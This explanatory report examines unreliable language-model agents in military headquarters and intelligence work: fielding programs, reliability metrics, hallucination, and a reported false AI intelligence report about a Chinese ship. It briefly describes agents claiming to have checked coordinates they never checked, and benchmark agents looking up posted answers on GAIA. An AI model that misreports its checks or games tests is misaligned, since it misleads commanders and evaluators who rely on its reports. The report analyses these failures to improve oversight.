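# Unreliable Language-Model Agents in Military Command and Intelligence Work

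## What language-model agents do in a military headquarters

A military headquarters exists to help a commander make decisions. Its staff gather information about the enemy, work out plans, write orders and track what subordinate units are doing. Most of this work results in documents, such as intelligence reports, estimates of what the enemy will do next, plans, orders and status reports. Any document that a headquarters produces for its commander is called a staff product.

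Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text in response to input. They summarise, translate and draft in seconds, which makes staff work an obvious use for them. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial models. During 2026 it began to field agents, which carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question at a time.

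### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can plan, act, read the result and continue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, requires this loop for a system to count as an agent. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and turns the outcome of each action into text for the model to read. More software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services and often gives it a memory. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), written for military readers, describes much the same arrangement, with a model wrapped in tools, memory and planning loops.

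If an officer asks where a particular ship was this morning, a chatbot without tools can only answer from patterns it learned in training, which ended months ago. An agent's model can produce a request, in a fixed format, to search a ship-tracking database. The harness detects the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then uses this longer input to produce its next output, which may be another search request if the records disagree or a draft paragraph if they agree. The cycle continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. Designers can also add checkpoints where the harness waits for a person to approve an action before carrying it out.

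Much of what can go wrong follows from this design. The model's only contact with the world is the text that the harness supplies, so if the database returns last year's record, the model works from that. Each output also becomes part of the input to the next step, so a mistake in the second step may still be there in the tenth. An agent may have edited a file, sent a message or queried another system before anybody checks its work, whereas a person reads a chatbot's reply before acting on it.

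Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" as shorthand. An agent "plans" when it produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person. These words don't imply that the agent understands or intends anything.

Agents have improved fastest at writing software. Reid and colleagues attribute this to how easily code can be checked. A program can test it automatically, errors surface quickly, and developers can use the results in training. Agents struggle more in law, where a qualified practitioner has to judge the work, and in long-range planning, where there is no correct plan to compare with the agent's. Intelligence estimates and campaign plans resemble legal work and long-range planning much more than they resemble code.

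### The work an agent enters

US doctrine divides intelligence work into recurring stages, which the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 2-0 Intelligence* lists as planning and direction; collection, processing and exploitation; analysis and production; dissemination; and evaluation and feedback, which goes on throughout. In the direction stage, a commander's staff decide what they need to know and who should find it out. Collection gathers raw material, such as photographs, intercepted signals and conversations with informants. Processing makes the material usable, for instance by translating it. Analysts then weigh it against the information they already have, write a report and send it to the people who need it. British doctrine has four steps, which the UK government's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* lists as direction, collection, processing and dissemination.

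Military intelligence covers enemy capabilities and tactics, leaders' intentions, terrain and weather, as well as the economy, social stability and health conditions (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A staff section that has to cover all these subjects will always have more material than it can read.

For planning, the US Army uses the military decision-making process, whose seven steps appear in *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army field manual. The staff handbook described in Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* still follows these steps. In this process, a course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission.

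| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | The staff take in the order from the headquarters above and divide up the time they have |
| 2. Mission analysis | They work out what the order requires, what the enemy and the ground allow, and which facts are missing |
| 3. Course-of-action development | They draft several ways to carry out the mission |
| 4. Course-of-action analysis | They play each draft against the enemy's likely responses in a war game |
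| 5. Course-of-action comparison | They judge the drafts against one another |
| 6. Course-of-action approval | The commander chooses one, perhaps with changes |
| 7. Orders production | The staff write the decision out as an order |

Subordinate units can start preparing before step seven. In the manual's diagram, headquarters sends them three warning orders along the way. A mistake in mission analysis can therefore reach the troops well before the finished order does.

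In practice, time is usually short. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army lessons-learned handbook, reports that units often omit steps and that their ability to plan in detail declined markedly over a decade of observations. A tool that drafts quickly is attractive to a staff short of time, but that staff also has little time to check the draft.

Once the order goes out, units begin reporting back up the chain of command. The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* divides operations into planning, preparing, executing and assessing, and assessment depends on these reports of where each unit is, what it has left, and whether it has carried out the order. Each headquarters on the way up condenses the reports it receives into one of its own, so the information that reaches the commander at the top has been summarized more than once.

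### One report, followed to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a commander has ships due to pass through a strait and wants to know whether an enemy missile battery has left its coastal base. An intelligence officer writes the question as a requirement. The next day, a satellite photographs the base and a listening post records a radio conversation. Image software marks the vehicles in the photograph, and a language model translates the conversation.

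An agent can then do much of the work. It can search older reports on the battery, compare the new material with them, and draft an assessment that the battery has probably moved to a site within range of the strait. An analyst reads the draft, perhaps changes it, and releases it. The planning staff receive the assessment but not the photograph or the recording, which stay with the people who processed them.

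In mission analysis, the assessment becomes the planning fact that missiles can reach the strait. An agent can now read it together with the order from above and draft courses of action. The US Army Research Laboratory has an experimental system for this step, COA-GPT. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army officer, examines it in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. The staff give the model military doctrine and the mission details, which they supply as text and images. The model proposes a course of action and revises it when they object. Once they approve it, a simulation awards ten points for destroying an enemy force or seizing key ground, subtracts ten for a friendly unit lost or driven back, and separately counts losses on each side.

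According to Gallitelli, COA-GPT produces dozens of alternatives in seconds, while a staff normally needs hours or days and has time to consider only two or three. But Gallitelli objects that the system plans as if every unit's exact position were known. In the invented case, all the alternatives would therefore place the battery where the assessment put it.

The commander chooses the northern channel. The staff write the order, with or without a model's help, and the ships sail. As the ships report their positions, an agent can merge the messages into one status summary for the commander. By then several documents have restated the location of the battery, and one of them may have omitted the word "probably". Provenance, the record of which source, person or program each claim in a report came from, would let a reader trace the location back to one photograph and one conversation. That record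 is lost unless every person or agent that rewrites the claim includes it.

### What the US military has fielded

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and started seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). The department announced the plan three days later in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

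Three of the projects concern headquarters work. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to about three million military and civilian personnel. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a playbook for building agents that do administrative work. Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months. The memorandum also calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. In it, Hegseth judged moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A headquarters may therefore get a new model every few months, and what its staff learned about the old model's mistakes may no longer apply.

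GenAI.mil, the portal for commercial models, grew quickly. It had 1.5 million users by June 2026, when *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described officials using it to draft reports to Congress. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that the portal had 1.7 million users, about half a million of whom used generative AI nearly every day. He estimated that only about 80,000 people in the department used such tools when the second Trump administration began. That same week, another official claimed that more than 2 million people had used the portal in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The portal's users in one week cannot outnumber its total users, so the two officials were presumably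 counting different things.

The number of agents may matter more than the number of users. In April a senior official said that the workforce had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil to help with their jobs. An intelligence security official, quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, welcomed people building their own agents but said that tracking how every one performs is a major challenge. By this account, governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Mazol has said that the department will also extend frontier models from its unclassified network to its secret and top-secret networks, where much of the work on real operations takes place.

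Agent Network launched publicly on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. MeriTalk lists operational planning and predictive targeting among the intended uses.

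The department also said in the announcement that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Keeping commanders in charge does not ensure that the options they receive are good. A commander who receives options within seconds has to choose based on what the agents found and how they described it. The announcement promised rigorous testing but gave no accuracy figures.

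Agent Network builds on software from Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, and from a smaller firm, Lumbra. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence from many sources. More than 100,000 personnel use it, Harper (2026) reported in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted by Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. With fewer separate systems, there are fewer independent records to contradict a wrong entry in Maven. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes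 Maven available service-wide*.

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in wartime for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The command declined to comment on the systems used in its operation against Iran. The sources did not say whether Claude worked as an agent or answered analysts' questions one at a time, so the report is evidence that language models have come close to combat decisions, but weaker evidence about agents.

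The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report relayed in Korean by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The removal was about two months late because Claude was built into so many systems, including Maven, where it sorted and analysed information. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that an appeals court upheld in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

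Other suppliers are continuing the work. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), that agreed in May to put their technology on classified networks. The stated purposes were, among others, to "streamline data synthesis" and "augment warfighter decision-making".

Other commands have pursued their own agent projects since the summer. Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). During the Iran war, technologists working alongside US Transportation Command staff prototyped dozens of applications, including AI bots (Vincent, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026).

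Outsiders, meanwhile, have less information. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Maven and Agent Network, became the Super Intelligence Office after the president ordered agencies in September to change their terminology. By late November its website listed only two officials, and Vincent could not get the Pentagon to confirm who directs Maven.

Less is public about other countries. Gallitelli, citing the Saratoga Foundation, reports that Russia's 27th Central Research Institute is developing an automated command system that would analyse intelligence, generate battle plans and find the best one for a given situation. As described, it would perform the functions of both Agent Network and COA-GPT. The system is still being researched, and it is unclear from the description whether it uses a language model.

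### Failure without malice

This report assumes that the model has no hidden aims, that no enemy has entered the network, and that the staff want the agent to work. It does not cover two other dangers that researchers study. Training could leave a model with aims of its own that it conceals, and an enemy could plant false data or hidden instructions where the agent would read them.

An agent can still invent a finding, which can then enter an intelligence report, as with a false report about a Chinese ship. It can repeat a record that was correct last year but is now out of date. It can say that it checked a list of coordinates when it checked none of them, or make a small error early in a plan that carries through every later step. It can also follow the letter of an order but miss the commander's intent, the short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. A tired staff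 officer can make all of these mistakes too. A headquarters needs to know how often an agent makes them and whether anyone can predict which tasks will cause them.

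## What it means for an agent to be reliable

Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent performs. It differs from capability, which is the difficulty of the tasks the agent can sometimes complete, and from average accuracy, which is the share of tasks it gets right. A military staff could know both and still not know which of the agent's outputs are wrong.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

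Suppose two agents each summarise a hundred reports a day for an intelligence staff, and each gets ninety right. The steady agent fails on every report that gives positions in an outdated map reference system, and on no others. The erratic agent fails on ten reports at random, and its wrong summaries look just like its correct ones.

The staff can work around the steady agent's errors. A clerk or a simple program picks out the ten reports with old map references and passes them to an analyst, and the agent does the rest. With the erratic agent, an analyst who checks ten summaries will find one error on average and miss nine. To find them all, the analyst has to check all hundred, which uses up much of the time the agent saved. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that developers can debug a fixed, identifiable set of failures and put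 safeguards around it, but can't do this when the failures change from run to run.

The steady agent is better only once somebody has noticed the pattern in its errors. Until then it may be worse, because it repeats the same mistake and a second run won't reveal it. A second run does expose the erratic agent's random errors, and if those errors were independent, taking the majority answer from three runs would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 97%. Comparing runs works less well for an intelligence estimate, since two prose versions can differ in many ways without either being wrong.

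Reliability is also separate from alignment, which concerns whether an agent pursues the aims its users want it to. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals. An agent with no aims of its own can still be erratic.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two easily confused measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is above 99.99%, but pass^8 is only about 43% (0.9⁸).

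The steady agent scores 90% on both pass@k and pass^k, however many attempts it gets, because it either always or never succeeds at a given task. The erratic agent, whose results vary between attempts at the same task, scores higher than the steady one on pass@8 but lower on pass^8. Pass@k suits work where a staff can pick the best of several drafts, such as courses of action. Pass^k is the better guide for a status report that goes to the commander every morning, because the report has to be right every time.

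To estimate these figures, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, for example, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 80%. The formulas assume that earlier attempts do not change the outside world for later ones. An agent that sends a message or alters a database on its first attempt violates that assumption unless the testers reset everything.

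*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that success in every observed run does not establish a true success rate of 100%. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing twenty runs in a row. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that studies often report only an average success rate, and too often from a single run.

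Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether each attempt left the company's records exactly as they should be. Four of the models form two pairs with similar averages:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
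|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is a real example of the steady agent, and Kimi-K3 of the erratic one. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model in the study, but on four tasks in five it passed some runs and failed others. GPT-6 Astra's results varied on only a quarter of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra also had lower average accuracy than OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, but it passed 80% more tasks on every run, so reliability can rise while average accuracy falls.

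A user of GPT-6 Astra would still need a way to recognise the 147 tasks it never passed. The subject of a task isn't enough to identify them, since the model's success rate ranged from 47% in car insurance to 72% in retail. Steadiness can also depend on what the task requires. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on tasks labelled "go" than on those labelled "stop", while Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on the "stop" tasks.

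### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. The range of requests and working conditions an agent will meet is also open-ended. This is true in a headquarters, where the questions change as the war does.

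The Princeton researchers derived twelve measures of reliability from four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
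| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and computing use between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded, divided by normal accuracy |
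| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| | Discrimination | How often a success carries higher confidence than a failure, across all such pairs |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
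| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that have any |

For outcome consistency, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. The average excludes safety because otherwise an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the world or keep a memory.

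Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

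Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The most accurate agent completed 80.0% of tasks, almost five times the 16.7% completed by the least accurate, but its overall reliability score was less than a quarter higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.69.

That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. An agent that fails at everything is perfectly consistent, so weak agents start with high scores and have less room to improve. It is fairer to compare how far each agent falls short of perfect. Between those two agents, the failure rate fell by about three quarters and the gap to perfect reliability fell by about half.

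Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. Princeton University lists two agents that each completed about 50% of tasks but had outcome consistency scores of 0.67 and 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the formula for outcome consistency in the final version of their paper. The preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so scores calculated with it are not comparable with those from the corrected formula.

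Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, especially on the GAIA benchmark. Two staff officers who ask the same question in different words could therefore get answers of different quality. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

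An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so with high enough accuracy the pattern of an agent's failures would stop mattering. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle, but they think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. None of the 15 agents came close to that level.

The study is limited as evidence about work in military headquarters. Neither benchmark is military, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each. They also removed a source of randomness from the models' output where they could, which may make the agents look steadier than they would be in use. But the 15 models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whose results in Li and colleagues' tests suggest that some newer models have become more consistent.

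### Confidence a commander can act on

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the claims it marks as 80% likely turn out to be true. To measure this, researchers group an agent's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

A commander needs calibrated assessments because the right decision depends on how likely they are to be wrong. In the earlier example of the strait, an agent assessed that a missile battery had probably moved within range. The commander might reroute the ships at once if the probability were 95%, but send a drone to look first if it were 60%. If claims that the agent marks as 90% likely are true only 55% of the time, a commander who relies on them is taking a risk that he or she might well have refused had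 the agent given the true probability.

Calibration alone doesn't show an analyst which answers to check. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the analyst find the errors. For that, the agent also needs discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence on correct answers than on wrong ones. The 15 agents had discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

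The most accurate agent had the lowest discrimination score, 0.54. Its Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, was 0.81 (higher is better here). It would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues obtained these figures by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave ratings there that were even modestly useful for setting aside doubtful answers. A staff would probably do better to keep its own record of how often an agent has been right on each type of task.

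### Right, but unable to show why

Suppose an agent has correctly located enemy missile batteries 98 times out of 100 but leaves no record of the photographs or messages it used. It can still be reliable under the definition above, because the definition concerns performance and doesn't require reasons. Compasses also provide no reasons for their readings, but staffs rely on them because people have tested them thoroughly in the conditions where staffs use them.

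It is hard to know whether an agent's past results apply to the next case. While checking their GAIA tests, the Princeton researchers found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers and looked them up. A measure of accuracy would count those answers as successes because they were right. Only the log of the agent's steps showed that it had used a method that would not work on a question whose answer nobody had posted. The researchers have since blocked access to the common sites.

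A long record of correct results may be enough to show that an agent is reliable at a task that recurs often and has answers a staff can soon check, such as reading hull numbers from photographs. For an estimate of what an enemy will do next week, there may be few comparable cases, and the staff may not learn the truth until after the commander has acted, if ever. They then have to judge the evidence behind the estimate, so an analyst needs to be able to trace each claim to the original photograph or message and check it. An explanation that the agent writes afterwards is a poor substitute, because the model can invent that too.

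## Invented findings that become intelligence reports

A language model can invent an explanation as easily as a fact, because it produces both in the same way. Researchers call such an invention a hallucination, meaning a statement that a model presents as fact but that neither its sources nor the world supports. A model asked about books might describe a novel nobody wrote. CNN reported that in spring 2026 a model hallucinated a cargo of nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship, and that US forces were preparing to board the ship before anyone found the mistake.

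### Why models invent

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The model learns grammar and spelling well because the same patterns recur millions of times, but it learns arbitrary facts badly. A ship's name, flag and route don't determine its cargo, for example. A model asked about the cargo still has to produce some words, and the most likely ones are those that usually appear in sentences about cargo. The answer sounds right because it follows the same patterns as a true one.

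*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that after the first stage of training, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is true. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum depends on the share that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Most of what an intelligence staff wants to know about an enemy has never appeared in public text.

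Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right is therefore worth p points on average, and an admission of ignorance is worth none. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers announce a threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average value of a guess is then

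p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. One threshold won't suit a whole headquarters. An analyst looking for leads may want to see a 30% possibility, while a commander deciding whether to board a ship needs something much firmer.

The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's 2025 figures compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each with one correct answer, that tests what a model remembers. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

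### Real documents, false readings

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can work from them instead of from memory. This prevents many inventions, but the model can still misinterpret the passages, for example when they don't answer the question or when two of them concern different companies with similar names.

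Suppose a ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, includes vacuum pumps, and an intercepted message links the buyer's parent company to a weapons laboratory. Vacuum pumps are used in both uranium enrichment and food packing. A model could cite these two accurate records as evidence that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment. An analyst who only checked that the documents existed would find nothing wrong.

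Civilian tests often find this kind of error. *HalluHard*, a benchmark published in February 2026, uses 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming to start conversations with models. The models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge fetches the cited material to check whether it supports the claims. The best combination tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Even with search, models often made claims that their cited sources did not support.

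Specialised tools have had the same problem. In a 2024 study, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve real case law. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, meaning that they misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support their answer.

None of these percentages is the rate for intelligence reports. SimpleQA measures memory and *HalluHard* measures the use of sources, so a model's score on one can't be compared with its score on the other. Both use questions chosen to be difficult, which makes the rates higher than in routine work, and developers have since replaced the models tested. But intelligence sources are often fragmentary and some are meant to deceive, which could raise the rate. To learn its own rate, a command will have to check a sample of its reports against the original sources.

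The agencies knew about the danger. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" in a story carried by Fortune (2024). It is sensible to be that wary of a chatbot's reply, but it is harder to stay wary when the reply arrives as an official report.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

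The report came from a special operations analyst who had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst then also used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered the error and that AI had helped produce the report, and they called off the operation.

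CNN had four anonymous sources, but they did not all vouch for every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces enough of CNN's wording to show who supported what:

| Detail | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other |
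| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The last of these is one person's opinion about what might have happened. The first three, which are serious enough on their own, describe events that several people say took place.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes, whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. The chatbot used secret material from government databases, which a public chatbot can't search. Either the tool ran on a classified network or the analyst copied secrets into a tool that did not, which would itself have been a serious security breach.

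This gap also affects how much the case can show about agents. The chatbot was working as an agent if it searched the databases itself and continued from what it found, but it was answering a question if the analyst pasted in the material. Accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. Ynet says the analyst worked at Special Operations Command, using information from its Pacific branch in Hawaii, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says the analyst worked in the Pacific branch itself.

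### The official response

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific commented to CNN. The news agency AFP also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, for comment, but had received no reply when it published its story, which The Straits Times ran as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The public account therefore still depends on CNN's four sources.

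Within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence, wrote to Hegseth and to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked both men to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and a strike on Minab, Iran, that reportedly relied on outdated data. They also asked about any other serious failures the military had not disclosed. The senators relied on press reports and wrote of a "potential" hallucination, so their letter doesn't independently confirm the story. It is not publicly known whether either inspector general has opened an inquiry.

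The senators also wrote that strong standards should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No staff could promise error-free reports, with or without AI. A rule stating what staff must check before releasing a report would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can find out whether they checked it.

Shen Yi of Fudan University told China's state-run Global Times that China and the United States need ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, and that they could set these up without sharing algorithms or sensitive data (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing could not easily have told a chatbot's mistake from a deliberate provocation.

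### The checks that should have stopped it

US intelligence agencies had rules against unsupported findings long before they had language models. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and rewrote in 2015. Its nine standards of tradecraft require analysts, among other things, to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. A companion, Directive 206, requires them to cite their sources.

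Directive 203 also defines words for probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Analysts must distinguish this likelihood from their confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence, and may not put the two in the same sentence. An analyst could judge with low confidence that a ship is very likely to be carrying weapons parts, if the only evidence is one ambiguous message. When a chatbot reports a single percentage, the reader can't tell whether it refers to likelihood or confidence.

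Directive 203 covers finished analysis by the intelligence agencies. CNN called the document "a standard intelligence report", which could mean either finished analysis or a report of raw information, for which the rules differ. The directive is still useful for identifying what was lost, because every stage of the case weakened the report's provenance.

The analyst began with intelligence about a manifest. At that point, the analyst could still have checked the claim in minutes by reading the entry for the cargo. If the entry named a pump or a machine part, the analyst could have asked a weapons specialist what it was for. The chatbot's answer was a reason to read the manifest, but the analyst seems to have relied on the answer instead.

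Merging intercepted signals with public material made the problem worse, because the chatbot's conclusion may not have appeared in any of the documents it used. If so, the conclusion was a judgement under Directive 203, and the report should have labelled it as one. Mixing sources can also make a finding look corroborated when it isn't. A reader who sees that a finding draws on both signals and open sources may assume that each is evidence of nuclear components, when one might only have identified the ship and the other its owner. The second analyst in Feng's article, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources, which works only if each source supports the claim separately.

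Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. When people wrote such reports, proper formatting was weak evidence of vetting, because someone trained in the format had spent time with the material and had to fill in the sourcing. A model can produce the same layout from any text in seconds. Officials learned of AI's role only when they looked into the report, so either nothing in the document disclosed it or they had missed the disclosure.

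A second person should have compared the report's main claim with the original intercepts before release, but whether anyone reviewed the report is not public. The officers planning the interception could have asked the analyst's command what the finding was based on before they sent up aircraft. People who receive a report often lack access to the intercepts behind it, so the officers probably could not have checked the finding themselves and had to trust the report's format.

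### Blaming the analyst

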